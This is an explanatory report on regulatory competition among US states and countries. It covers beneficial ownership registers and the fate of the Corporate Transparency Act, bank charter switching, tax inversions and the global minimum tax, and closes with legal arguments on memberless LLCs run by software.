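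Pressure from larger countries probably explains much of this. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, compared the experiment with a database of laws in 61 jurisdictions. Most offshore centers had weaker laws against dirty money than the large economies in 2000, but by 2015 many had stricter ones, at least on paper, after the large economies pressed them to change. Tax havens depend on company formations even more than Delaware does, so this history is evidence against the idea that competition for charters always defeats disclosure rules. The United States did much of the pressing but faced far less pressure itself.

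However, stricter laws have not clearly changed what providers do. The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, drawing on a pool of more than 6,000 providers. Findley and colleagues give only early results, which show no apparent improvement over the decade and perhaps a decline.

Both experiments measured what providers wrote in emails, and a provider that sounded lax might still have asked for a passport before filing anything. The many providers that didn't reply may have been turning away a suspicious customer or ignoring a foreign one. Even a certified passport may belong to a nominee, and a customer can often avoid providers by filing directly with the government. Still, several countries that license and inspect providers had near-perfect records in the first experiment, so such rules can work if someone enforces them.

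### The Corporate Transparency Act

In 2018 LoPucki called beneficial ownership disclosure "not a presently viable reform" in the United States. Bills to require it had been pending in Congress for nearly a decade, and a tracking website had given the 2016 version a 1% chance of passing. But on January 1, 2021, Congress overrode President Trump's veto of a defense bill that included such a requirement, the Corporate Transparency Act.

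The 2017 version would have had the states collect owners' names. The final act gave the job to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury Department. This kept states from competing over the reporting requirement, because Larkspur would have had to file the same report whether its charter came from Delaware or Nevada.

A company had to report everyone who owned or controlled at least 25% of it or had substantial control over it. It had to give each person's name, birth date, address and identity document number, and keep the information current. Larkspur would therefore have had to name Nora. The act exempted 23 kinds of organization, including banks, listed companies and larger businesses with staff and offices in the United States. Law enforcement had access to the database, but the public did not.

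Companies began reporting their owners under the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2024, and about 32 million had to file. Small-business groups and others sued, arguing that Congress had exceeded its powers. On December 3, 2024, four weeks before the main deadline, a federal judge in Texas blocked the act nationwide. The Supreme Court suspended that order on January 23, 2025, but a similar order from a second Texas judge remained in force until February 18. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, then set a new deadline of March 21. On March 2, Treasury announced that it would not enforce the act against US citizens or US companies.

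The government later won the constitutional argument, but by then the act applied to almost no one. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* reports that a federal appeals court upheld the act in December 2025. The court held that the act, on its face, was within Congress's power over commerce and did not violate the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. In October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear two further challenges, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*.

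### The rules of March 2025 and August 2026

The act lets the treasury secretary exempt a "class of entities" if the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security agree in writing. The treasury secretary must also find that reports from that class "would not serve the public interest" and "would not be highly useful" in fighting crime. In March 2025 Secretary Scott Bessent used this power to exempt every company formed in the United States. Under the interim rule, about 20,000 foreign companies still had to report, roughly one in every 1,600 of the companies originally covered. They no longer had to name owners who were US persons.

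A final rule made the reporting exemptions for US companies and US persons permanent on August 14, 2026. Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz explain in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* that FinCEN will also search its database once and delete what US companies and US persons had already reported. It will use documents such as passports and driver's licenses to identify US persons. It will keep information on US persons in reports filed after February 10, 2027.

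Treasury's case rests mainly on cost. FinCEN's interim rule, *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), cited the bureau's earlier estimate that first reports would take $21.7 billion worth of labor in the first year, or about $680 per company. Costs would have been much lower after that. Most of the companies affected were small and law-abiding, and President Trump had ordered agencies to cut the cost of regulation. Banks would still have to ask companies about their owners. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) quoted Bessent as saying that the final rule removed a burden "without compromising our national security."

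A cost of $680 is a real expense for a small shop, though LoPucki had argued that the work would be trivial because most companies have a single owner. FinCEN acknowledged that some of the savings may not exist, because a company may have to gather the same information to open a bank account. Its estimate of the benefits was much weaker than its estimate of the costs. It conceded that exempting US companies could create illicit finance risks, and that it had not done the analysis needed to measure the value of the lost information. In 2022, Treasury had itself identified the lack of timely ownership information as a key weakness.

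FinCEN kept the reporting requirement for foreign companies because it considers them a greater danger to national security. But the exemption depends on where a company is chartered, not on who owns it. A Cypriot company registered in California has to report its Russian owner. If the same person owns a Delaware company, neither has to report anything. Foreign owners can therefore avoid disclosure by choosing an American charter, which weakens FinCEN's national security argument.

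Supporters of the original register made similar complaints. Scott Greytak of the campaign group Transparency International U.S. said that Treasury had given drug cartels a "blueprint" for financing operations inside the United States (Leddy, *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*). The FACT Coalition, another campaign group, warned that FATF, which was then evaluating the country, might censure it.

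On October 27, 2026, twenty states and the District of Columbia sued to restore the register, arguing that Treasury has in effect repealed an act of Congress. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026), they also argue that FinCEN announced, without public notice, that it would delete records that might contain evidence of unsolved crimes. The exemptions remain in force for now, and it is unclear whether FinCEN has begun deleting records, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*.

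The main legal question is whether a power to exempt a class of companies can cover nearly all of them. Treasury points out that the act required it to minimize the burden on business and gave the secretary broad discretion. Business Law Today's *What Fresh Hell Can This Be?* objects to the interim rule because courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things like those on the list, because they expect clear authority from Congress for decisions of great importance, and because the rule contradicts Congress's own findings. The last objection seems the strongest, since Congress passed the act after finding that anonymous companies formed in the United States were a problem.

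### Who undid the register

LoPucki expected charter competition to protect anonymity because states would not want to lose business by asking for owners' names, and Congress would not want to damage a major American industry. Congress did create a register that no company could escape by changing states, but the Treasury then dismantled it. It did so without any charter state offering companies a better deal, and no company had to move.

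Delaware and Nevada are among the plaintiffs trying to bring the register back. A federal register would not drive companies from one state to the other, so it threatens them less than a state register would. But the lawsuit was brought by attorneys general, who do not sell charters, and the dispute has largely followed party lines. All 21 attorneys general in the lawsuit are Democrats. In June 2026 more than two dozen Republican attorneys general urged the Supreme Court to hear a challenge to the act, arguing that the power to regulate companies belongs to the states, according to Bloomberg Law's *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review* (2026).

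In most states, the secretary of state's office registers companies, and some secretaries of state have opposed the act. The Montana Secretary of State's *Secretary Christi Jacobsen, multiple states file in lawsuit over Biden business regulations* describes a court filing against the act that secretaries of state from several states supported. LoPucki records that Delaware and other states resisted an earlier bill, arguing that it would be costly and would probably discourage people from forming companies. The income states earn from chartering companies may therefore have helped delay the register for a decade, but it doesn't explain the repeal.

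Competition also helps explain why the states have not replaced the reporting requirement that Treasury removed. Delaware and Nevada are asking a federal court to make FinCEN collect the names of company owners, which neither state collects. If Delaware alone began collecting them, owners who wanted privacy could go to Nevada or Wyoming. LoPucki's account thus explains state law better than federal law. Congress overcame the competition, but the result depended on an agency that could reverse its policy within a few months.

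### What other checks remain

New York's 2023 LLC Transparency Act was meant to cover LLCs formed in New York as well as those formed elsewhere. The legislature borrowed key definitions from the federal act, so the federal exemption for American companies raised doubts about whether the state law still covered them. Legislators passed a bill in 2025 to restore the wider coverage, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it that December. When the law took effect in January 2026, it applied only to LLCs formed outside the United States.

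Banks are now the main check on who owns American companies. A 2016 FinCEN rule required them to identify a company's beneficial owners each time it opened an account, but FinCEN loosened the rule in February 2026. Morrison Foerster explains that banks can now limit these checks to when a customer opens its first account, when they have reason to doubt the earlier information, and when their own risk procedures require it. Treasury cited the bank checks in defense of its exemption, but they may be reduced further because FinCEN must also revise the rule itself to fit the smaller register.

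Bank records are a poor substitute for a register. They are spread across thousands of institutions, and the police have to know which bank to ask. They omit companies that own a house or a patent but have no American account. Banks in many countries have also done a poor job of identifying who owns companies. David Lewis, then FATF's executive secretary, said in 2019 that the preventive measures expected of banks had a "100% failure rate". Findley and colleagues quote him in explaining why they doubt that formal rules are enough.

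Britain has gone much further than the United States. Since 2016 its companies have had to name anyone who holds more than 25% of the shares or votes, or who controls the company in other ways, in a register anyone can search for free. For years the registrar, Companies House, accepted most filings without checking them. Since November 2025 new directors and controlling owners have had to verify their identities, and existing ones got about a year to do the same. This makes it harder to register an invented person or use a stranger's name, but it does not prove that the person who passes the check controls the company.

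A 2018 directive opened the ownership registers of EU countries to the public. In November 2022 the European Court of Justice struck down general public access because it interfered too much with owners' privacy and the protection of their personal data. Luxembourg, the Netherlands and other countries quickly closed their registers to the public, though police and tax authorities could still use them. A 2024 directive requires member states to give access by July 2026 to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists and campaigners investigating financial crime. Companies must still report their owners, so Europe's registers still hold most of the kinds of information that FinCEN is deleting.

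### Could a register expose a company with no owner?

All these registers assume that every chain of ownership ends with a human. *The Puppet Masters* states that a beneficial owner is "always a natural person", and FinCEN said in its guidance on the original act that it expected every company to have at least one person with substantial control. A company run entirely by software would not fit this assumption. LoPucki argues that disclosure would still help, because such a company would have to either admit that no human controlled it or falsely name someone. Investigators could question anyone it named and judge whether the claim was plausible.

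His argument is weaker where a company can truthfully report that it has no beneficial owner. A British company with five equal owners has nobody above the 25% threshold, and it can lawfully state that it has no one to register if none of them controls it in another way. A software-run company could make the same statement without attracting much attention. Under EU rules, a company that can't identify an owner must name a senior manager instead. This gives investigators someone to question but may hide that no owner exists.

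A false name might also be harder to expose than LoPucki suggests. A criminal's front man can usually tell the police who hired him, but someone a program hired online might believe the instructions came from a person, and would have nobody to identify. Britain would have the best chance of noticing, because every company there needs at least one human director whose identity the registrar can check. But the registrar can't tell from that check whose instructions the director follows.

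## Bank charters and tax inversions: two kinds of move that Congress restricted

Congress wrote the Corporate Transparency Act so that no company could escape it by changing states. In 2004 it had already made it harder for American companies to cut their US tax by putting themselves under a foreign parent company, and in 2010 it had limited how banks could switch supervisors. Congress had strong leverage in both cases. Banks depend on federal deposit insurance wherever they are chartered, and Congress decides who owes US tax even though it can't change Irish or Bermudan company law.

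### How a bank could choose its supervisor

A bank's charter, unlike an ordinary corporate charter, determines who examines its books. Since 1863, American banks have been able to choose between a state charter and a national one from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). Until 2011, savings banks that specialize in home loans, called thrifts, could also get a federal charter from the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS).

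| Charter | Supervisor | Who pays for examinations |
|---|---|---|
| National bank | OCC | The banks, through fees |
| State bank in the Federal Reserve System | State banking department and the Federal Reserve (the Fed) | The banks pay the state but not the Fed |
| Other state bank | State banking department and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | The banks pay the state but not the FDIC |
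| Federal thrift, until 2011 | OTS | The thrifts, through fees |

When a bank changed its charter, its old regulator lost the fees the bank had been paying. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) summarizes a debate much like the one over Delaware. Defenders of the system say that competition reduces unnecessary rules and lets a bank escape an overbearing supervisor. Critics, including the Fed chairman Arthur Burns in 1974, have warned that supervisors would compete by being lax. *Neglect and Inaction*, a report by the Center for Responsible Lending, an advocacy group, argued after the financial crisis that the OCC and OTS had come to see banks as customers and avoided any action that might drive them away.

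Countrywide Financial, one of the country's largest mortgage lenders, changed supervisors shortly before the crisis. The OCC supervised its bank, and the Fed supervised the holding companies that owned the bank. In December 2006 Countrywide applied to turn the bank into a thrift. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) announced its approval three months later (*OTS Approves Countrywide Application*, 2007). The bank kept the same premises and business, but the OTS now supervised both the bank and its holding companies.

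National Mortgage News quoted Countrywide's chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, as saying that the change aligned supervision with the company's "strategic objectives". The official inquiry into the financial crisis gave less flattering reasons, which Agarwal and colleagues repeat. The OCC had begun to examine Countrywide's property appraisals more closely, and the Fed disliked its option ARMs, adjustable-rate loans that let borrowers pay less than the interest they owed. According to HousingWire, the OTS also required lenders to hold less capital to absorb losses.

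The OTS had a financial reason to welcome Countrywide. UPI (2008) reported that the agency competed with other regulators for the largest firms and had made "a big score". Washington Mutual, the largest thrift it supervised, provided 12% to 15% of the agency's revenue in the years before the crisis.

It is hard to say how much harm the switch did. Countrywide had made most of its worst loans before it, and Bank of America bought the company in 2008 as its losses mounted. The government seized Washington Mutual, IndyMac and Downey that year, three of the largest thrifts under the OTS, but thrifts specialized in mortgages, so a housing crash would have hurt them badly under any supervisor. To find out whether one supervisor is more lenient than another, researchers need to see both judge the same bank.

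### State and federal examiners at the same bank

In a 2014 *Quarterly Journal of Economics* study, Agarwal and colleagues found a setting that came close to this. A 1994 law meant to reduce paperwork let state and federal examiners take turns at healthy state-chartered banks. They visited every 12 months, or every 18 months at smaller banks. The Texas banking department might examine a bank first, then the Fed or the FDIC, then Texas again.

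The fixed order matters because banks choose their charters. If OTS thrifts failed more often than national banks, the OTS might have been lax, or risky lenders might have chosen it. Under the rotation, a bank's condition does not determine who examines it next. Any one bank might have a bad year just as the federal examiners arrive, but over many banks and years, both sets of examiners should see banks in similar condition on average. A consistent difference in ratings should therefore come from the examiners.

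Examiners rate a bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on its capital, loan quality, management, earnings, cash position and exposure to market swings, and give it an overall rating, known as its CAMELS rating. A poor rating can raise a bank's deposit insurance premiums and block a merger. The researchers used ratings from 1996 to 2010. Most of the banks were small, and all had a rating of 1 or 2 when they entered a rotation.

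Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and state examiners 38%, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1, which the study's abstract describes as "almost twice as frequently". The Fed made 73% of the downgrades at the banks it examined, compared with 60% for the FDIC. Federal examiners also made 69% of the serious downgrades, to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing what the federal examiners had done. Of the rating's six parts, federal and state examiners differed most on management, which leaves the most room for judgment.

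During the stricter federal examiners' turns, the banks reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned lower profits. Their lending grew at the same rate as before, which is evidence against the worry that strict supervision reduces the supply of credit, at least over about a year.

The study also found a larger gap between federal and state ratings in states where more banks failed. The gap was about 40% larger for each standard deviation (roughly the typical difference from the average) in the failure rate. Individual banks were also 40% more likely to become "problem banks", with an overall rating of 4 or 5, when the gap in their past ratings was one standard deviation larger. This is probably because a lenient examination gives bad lending another year or more to grow before a stricter examiner arrives.

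This part of the study is weaker than the comparison of ratings. The rotation determined which examiners made each visit, but lenient banking departments weren't randomly distributed across states, and a state with a weak economy could have both lenient examiners and failing banks. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that these patterns don't prove causation, and add that the right number of troubled banks is above zero because useful lending carries some risk.

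The researchers also found little sign that examiners were corrupt or hoping for jobs at the banks. State examiners were more lenient when local unemployment was high, and in states that spent less on training. They were also about 30% more lenient with banks that were one standard deviation larger in size. Large banks pay more in fees and can more easily afford to switch charters. But they also employ more people and are harder to understand, so this finding doesn't isolate the effect of competition. More new banks opened or relocated in states with more lenient examiners.

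Both sets of examiners applied the same rules, so a uniform federal standard like the one William Cary wanted for corporations would not end regulatory arbitrage if companies could still choose who enforced it.

### What the Dodd-Frank Act closed

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished the OTS. According to HousingWire, the OCC had to absorb its operations by July 21, 2011. Banks could still choose between state and national charters, but the act restricted switching by banks in trouble. According to Justia's *Prohibition on conversion* (2019), section 612 bars a national bank from becoming a state bank while it is subject to a formal enforcement order or a memorandum of understanding over a significant matter. The OCC also may not approve a state bank's conversion to a national charter while the bank is subject to such an order or memorandum.

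Congress could do this because a bank has few ways around federal law. A software company that dislikes Delaware's rules can reincorporate in Nevada, but a bank that leaves one American supervisor comes under another, and all of them have to obey Congress. The crisis also created the political will to act, which had been missing during decades of complaints about lax supervision.

Healthy banks remained free to switch, and a joint statement by the supervisors, published by the OCC (2012), affirms that a bank may choose the charter that best suits its business. Many small banks reportedly moved from federal to state charters after the OCC took over from the OTS. Section 612 also takes effect late in a dispute. Countrywide reportedly wanted to escape closer scrutiny of appraisals and disapproval of certain loans, but such pressures trigger the ban only once a supervisor turns them into a formal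 order or memorandum. Abolishing the OTS therefore did more to prevent a move like Countrywide's than the ban would have.

The new supervisor can still approve a troubled bank's move, but it must send the old supervisors a plan for fixing the bank's problems, receive no objection from them within 30 days, and then carry out the plan. According to the 2012 statement, such exceptions would be rare and would generally require that the bank had already dealt with most of its problems or that its circumstances had changed substantially, for example through new management.

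### United Texas Bank and the national charter in 2026

United Texas Bank, a Dallas bank whose customers include digital asset companies, used the exception in May 2026. In 2023, examiners had found serious weaknesses in its anti-money-laundering controls, and in August 2024 the Fed and the Texas Department of Banking ordered it to fix them. It was still under that order when it applied for a national charter in November 2025. The OCC's *Corporate Decision #1375* (2026) approved the move on condition that the bank accept a new order with "substantively similar" requirements within three business days of converting. The Fed and the Texas department did not object.

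Michael Barr, a Fed governor, did. His *Statement on Conversion of United Texas Bank by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2026) describes section 612 as a limit on "charter shopping" and finds no compelling reason for an exception. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) in August, Senator Elizabeth Warren called on the OCC to revoke the new charter. She argued that the replacement order appeared to drop the original's separate requirements on corporate governance, including those on board membership. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended its own order on September 2.

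In the OCC's favor, the old supervisors could legally have blocked the move but chose not to, and the bank is still under an order to fix its controls. The OCC also required the bank to set limits on its business with foreign banks before converting. But in its letter, the OCC explains the procedure for an exception and doesn't claim that the bank had largely solved its problems. The supervisors themselves said that they expected exceptions to be rare, so they can relax that expectation. Congress barred this kind of move but let the supervisors decide when to allow it, much as it let the Treasury exempt companies from the ownership register.

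Other firms want national charters too. *CBW Bank applies to OCC for bank charter conversion* (Lucy, 2026) reported in July that a Kansas bank planning digital asset services had applied to switch from a state charter to a national one. On September 18 the OCC conditionally approved national trust bank charters for three digital asset firms, Bastion, Agora and Catena Labs (Lucy, 2026, *OCC OKs three digital asset firms for trust bank charters*). Agarwal and colleagues found federal examiners stricter than state ones, but the rotation they studied didn't include the OCC. A supervisor's appeal can also change with its leadership and with the business a bank wants to do.

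### Why a foreign parent lowered the tax bill

In an inversion, an American company becomes the subsidiary of a foreign one, usually with the same shareholders, managers and business as before. This could save a great deal of tax because the United States treats a company as American if it has an American charter, wherever it operates. Until 2018, American companies owed 35% federal tax on their worldwide profits, although they could usually put off the tax on foreign subsidiaries' profits until they brought the money home. A company with an Irish charter owed US tax only on its American business.

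Suppose Larkspur, the imaginary software company, now sells its software around the world. It combines with an Irish company, and a new Irish parent takes over both. Larkspur's shareholders swap their shares for shares in the parent, while its staff stay in California. Before 2018 the group could gain in several ways:

- The parent could own new foreign businesses directly, so their profits would never face US tax.
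- Larkspur's existing foreign subsidiaries could lend their accumulated cash to the parent without first paying US tax on it.
- Larkspur could borrow from the parent and deduct the interest. An interest payment of $100 million would save it $35 million in US tax, and the group could receive the money somewhere with a much lower rate.

Many members of Congress regarded inversions as "paper-shuffling enterprises", according to Thomson Reuters. Larkspur would have kept its American customers while paying less tax toward the American courts and roads it still used.

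### How section 7874 looks through the charter

Congress responded in 2004 with section 7874 of the tax code, which applies when three conditions are met (Zimet 2022). A foreign company must acquire substantially all of the American company's property, the American company's former shareholders must end up with a large enough share of the foreign company, and the combined group must lack substantial business activities in the country where the foreign company is chartered. Since 2012 the Treasury has counted those activities as substantial only if at least a quarter of the group's staff, payroll, assets and income are in that country.

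The penalty depends on the shareholders' stake. Suppose Larkspur is worth $6 billion, each side receives shares in the Irish parent in proportion to its value, and the group does little business in Ireland.

| Value of Irish partner | Stake of Larkspur's former shareholders | US tax result |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 86% | The parent pays tax as an American company |
| $2 billion | 75% | The parent counts as foreign, but Larkspur faces extra tax for ten years |
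| $6 billion | 50% | Section 7874 doesn't apply |

The stake is 80% if the partner is worth $1.5 billion and 60% if it is worth $4 billion. At 80% or more, the statute treats the parent as a domestic corporation for tax purposes, according to the text on OpenJurist. Irish law still governs the parent's board and shareholders, but the group owes the same US tax as if it had never moved.

If Larkspur's former shareholders own between 60% and 80% of the new foreign parent, Larkspur's taxable income can't fall below its "inversion gain" (the statute's term, quoted from PolicyRisk). This is mainly the profit from transferring or licensing property to the new foreign group. If Larkspur sold its software rights to the parent at a gain of $400 million and had $400 million in past losses, it could normally use the losses to offset the gain and owe nothing. Under Section 7874, it must pay tax on the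 full gain, or $140 million at the old 35% rate. DeNovio, McCrain and Pandolph (2022) call these consequences "harsh". But a company could avoid much of the cost by not moving its valuable property, and several large companies accepted a stake in this range.

Unlike California's section 2115, section 7874 doesn't tell a company how to elect its board, so Ireland has no competing rule to enforce. The US government can also collect the tax from a business with staff, customers and assets in the United States.

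Under the statute, a company can still look for a larger partner or sell itself to a foreign buyer. Founders can also take a foreign charter from the start, as the Brydes did with Centros. The statute does not cover this because no American company has moved.

### The Treasury's rules and the Pfizer merger

From about 2012, a growing number of American companies found foreign merger partners large enough to bring their own shareholders' stake in the combined company below 80%. In May 2014 Senator Carl Levin introduced a bill to lower the 80% threshold to 50% for two years. Congress didn't pass it, so the Treasury tightened the rules under the existing statute.

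In September 2014 the Treasury limited loans that let a new parent use the foreign subsidiaries' untaxed cash. It also restricted ways of manipulating the ownership figure. If Larkspur, for instance, paid its shareholders a special $1 billion dividend to shrink itself before the merger, the new rules added that money back when calculating the figure. The drug company AbbVie abandoned its $55 billion purchase of Shire the next month and blamed the change. Medtronic, a medical device maker, still bought Covidien, but borrowed money instead of using its foreign cash. A second set of rules, in November 2015, made it harder to put the new parent in a country where neither company was based.

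Four days later, Pfizer announced a merger with Allergan, an Irish-chartered drug company that operated largely from New Jersey. The deal was worth about $160 billion, and Pfizer expected its tax rate to fall from about 25% to 17% or 18%. Pfizer's shareholders would own about 56% of the combined company, below the 60% threshold.

Allergan had become large enough for this partly by buying American companies with its own shares. On April 4, 2016, the Treasury announced that it would not count shares a foreign company had issued for American companies in the previous three years. Out of every 100 shares in the merged company, Pfizer's shareholders would have held 56 and Allergan's 44. Excluding seven of Allergan's shares would have given Pfizer's side 56 of 93, just over 60%, and excluding 30 would have given it 56 of 70, or 80%. Allergan had issued far more than the equivalent of those seven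 shares to buy Forest Laboratories and the original Allergan in 2014 and 2015. Pfizer called off the merger two days after the announcement, citing the new rules, and paid Allergan $150 million for its costs.

In 2017 a federal court in Texas struck down the rule on recent acquisitions because the Treasury had put it into force without first asking for public comment. But the Treasury had also proposed the rule in the ordinary way, and in 2018 it made the remaining 2016 proposals final with some changes, according to Tax Notes. The restrictions on inversions thus survived the change from President Obama to President Trump, unlike the ownership register.

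### Did the rules or the 2017 tax cut stop inversions?

About twenty large American companies inverted between 2012 and 2016, but very few have done so since. The best evidence that the Treasury's rules worked comes from the seven months after April 2016, when the tax rate was still 35% and few people expected a large cut. Pfizer gave up a merger that would have saved it billions of dollars, and no deal of similar size replaced it. Johnson Controls was still able to invert that September by merging with the Irish company Tyco, because Tyco had not grown through recent purchases of American companies. Johnson Controls shareholders owned about 56% of the combined company.

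After the November 2016 election, companies had reason to wait for the tax cut that Republicans had promised, so the lull in 2017 could reflect either cause. In December 2017, Congress lowered the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% and ended US tax on most dividends from foreign subsidiaries, so companies no longer needed a foreign parent to bring their cash home. The law also limited interest deductions and added penalties for companies that inverted within the next ten years.

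In 2018 the chipmaker Broadcom moved its parent company from Singapore to Delaware. This fits the view that a US charter had become less expensive, although Broadcom was also trying to avoid a national security review of its bid for Qualcomm. But the 2017 law also created a minimum tax on foreign profits that applied to American parents and not to foreign ones, so companies still had some reason to invert. Few did, which suggests the restrictions still mattered. The Treasury's rules probably explain the deals that collapsed in 2014 and 2016, while the tax cut is a larger part of why companies stopped looking for new ones.

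### Letting other countries collect the tax

Section 7874 protects only US tax revenue, and only against American companies that move their parent. Any multinational can still report profits in a subsidiary in a low-tax country. No world legislature exists to forbid low rates, so in 2021 a group of 137 countries agreed on a global minimum tax, applied country by country, to reduce the benefit of reporting profits where rates are low. The tax, also called Pillar Two, sets a 15% rate for groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Side-by-Side Agreement Reshapes US Canadian Subsidiaries' Tax* (2026).

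Suppose a German group earns €100 million in a haven that taxes it at 3%. The haven collects €3 million, which is €12 million short of the minimum, leaving aside an allowance for real staff and equipment there. The agreement offers the missing €12 million to several governments in turn:

1. The haven can collect it through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If the haven doesn't, Germany collects it from the parent, under the "income inclusion rule".
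3. If Germany hasn't adopted that rule, other countries where the group operates can collect it, under the "undertaxed profits rule".

As long as one of these governments acts, the group pays €15 million, and the haven gains little by keeping its rate low. Bermuda had no corporate income tax until 2025, when it introduced a 15% tax on large multinationals.

This method avoids LoPucki's objection that rules cannot work until substantially all jurisdictions have adopted them. A country that stays out loses revenue to those that join, so it has a reason to copy them. But the method works only when there is a shortfall that another government can calculate and collect. Germany can use a corporate group's accounts to calculate how much tax a haven failed to charge, but it can't supply the name of an owner whom the haven never recorded. The method also needs enough large economies to take part,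 and the United States, the largest, had doubts.

### The exemption for American companies

The Trump administration demanded in early 2025 that American companies be exempt, according to Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax*. Congress was considering a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies, but dropped it after the other G7 countries agreed to an exemption in June. On January 5, 2026, the wider group, by then more than 145 countries, accepted a "side-by-side" arrangement.

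EY (2026) explains that groups with an American parent no longer have to pay under the income inclusion or undertaxed profits rules for financial years starting in 2026 or later. They still owe any domestic top-up tax a country charges on profits earned there. Bloomberg Law's *OECD Says 'Side-by-Side' Deal Will be Applied Jan. 1 by Nations* (2026) reports that some countries have to change their laws first, which may take up to a year.

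If Larkspur earned the €100 million through the same haven, the haven could still collect the missing €12 million, but Germany and other countries could not. Larkspur would instead owe the American minimum tax on foreign profits. That tax has a somewhat lower rate and averages profits across countries, so high taxes paid in Germany can make up for low taxes in the haven. A haven without a top-up tax can therefore still attract an American group.

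The US Treasury presents the deal as respecting each country's tax sovereignty, in a statement quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *OECD finalizes deal on global minimum tax with US carveout*. Milin and Georges, in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, call the new system "fragmented and flawed" but prefer it to abandoning the tax. In their view, much of the tax survives. The domestic top-up taxes support this view, since a haven that already has one would only lose money by repealing it.

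The exemption also makes the parent's legal home important again. A group can elect it only if its ultimate parent is in a country whose own minimum taxes qualify (Wolters Kluwer, 2026). A German group with the same subsidiaries as Larkspur doesn't get this treatment, but it might if it placed an American parent on top. The rest of the US tax system could easily cost the group more than it saved, but there is now an incentive to move a company's legal home to the United States, whereas Pfizer had an incentive to move its legal home to Ireland.

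## Companies with no human controller: the memberless LLC

The rules on bank charters and inversions worked by changing how much the people behind a company gained from moving it. Every company in the earlier sections had such people, even where public records didn't identify them. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), Florida State University law professor Shawn Bayern argued that an American company may not need anyone behind it. He read the statutes as allowing software to run a limited liability company (LLC) that nobody owned.

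### How an agreement can put software in charge

The law treats software as property, so a program can't own anything, sign a lease or sue a supplier. Until recently it could not easily hold money either, because banks open accounts only for people and legal entities. Bayern saw that Bitcoin, a digital currency with no central operator, let a program hold money without a bank. He imagined a program that runs a network of vending machines, pays people to install and fill them, and collects the takings. But the program would still need a legal person to act through in order to rent a warehouse or enforce a contract.

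An LLC is a legal person, and its operating agreement sets most of its rules. Bayern developed his argument in 2015 and restated it in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019). It has four steps:

1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member, or owner.
2. The operating agreement commits the LLC to act as the program decides.
3. The founder transfers the program and the machines to the LLC.
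4. The founder leaves, and the LLC carries on without a member.

Forming a single-member LLC and giving it property are routine. Letting a program make the company's decisions is less familiar, but companies already bind themselves to rules. An operating agreement could require the company to order 500 cans whenever its stock falls below 100, and a court could check whether it had done so. An agreement could also adopt whatever a program decides, as long as a court can verify the program's output. *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, 2016) therefore describes agreements and algorithms as having the same structure. The program doesn't have to be intelligent and could be as simple as a set of rules for reordering cans.

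One could object that an agreement to follow a program's output is too vague to enforce. Bayern answered that courts enforce much vaguer contracts, and that a founder could make this one as precise as necessary. The main dispute is over the founder's departure.

### The 90-day rule

LLCs sometimes lose their last member by accident. In one of Bayern's examples, two parents put the family's assets into an LLC. After both die, their children have thirty days to decide whether to become members, and until then the company has none.

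Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute that several states have adopted, an LLC can temporarily have no members, but it dissolves after 90 consecutive days without one. On its face, this rule would end the vending machine company about three months after the founder left.

Bayern replied that the 90-day limit is only a default rule, which an operating agreement can override. The model act lists the provisions that an agreement can't override. The list includes a member's right to ask a court to dissolve the company for fraud or oppression, but not the 90-day limit. An agreement could therefore remove the limit and let the company continue indefinitely. Bayern conceded that the omission may be an oversight.

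New York's default limit is 180 days or any "other period as is provided for in the operating agreement", according to *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, Burri and colleagues, 2017). This wording supports Bayern's view that founders can change the limit, but gives less support to the idea that they can abolish it, because a period normally has an end.

Bayern thinks it would be enough for one state to allow memberless LLCs. Under the internal affairs doctrine, other states would have to accept a memberless LLC from New York much as they accept any other New York company.

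### English, German and Swiss versions

The 2017 article looked for similar openings in Europe and found narrower ones.

| Country | Most promising form | Can it exist without members? | Which humans does it need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Limited liability partnership | No, but both of its two members can be companies | None directly |
| Germany | Private company (GmbH) | Probably only until it dissolves | At least one director |
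| Switzerland | Foundation | Yes, always | At least three trustees |

An ordinary British company needs at least one human director, but a limited liability partnership doesn't, and its members can agree to treat a program's decisions as the partnership's own. If its members are two companies, they would still have to approve the partnership's accounts and official returns, and each company would normally have a human director.

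German lawyers have argued about the *Keinmann-GmbH*, or "no-man company", since 1915. A GmbH can lose its last member if, for example, it inherits the shares of its only owner. Most scholars think such a company may exist for a while but must eventually dissolve. One of their main reasons is that it has nobody to make decisions. Bayern and colleagues point out that this reason is much weaker if software can make them, though German law would still require a human director.

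A Swiss foundation has no members, because it is a fund that someone has dedicated to a purpose. It could use software to run a public archive. But a government authority permanently supervises the foundation, and one that existed only to keep a program running might be unlawful because it would benefit nobody.

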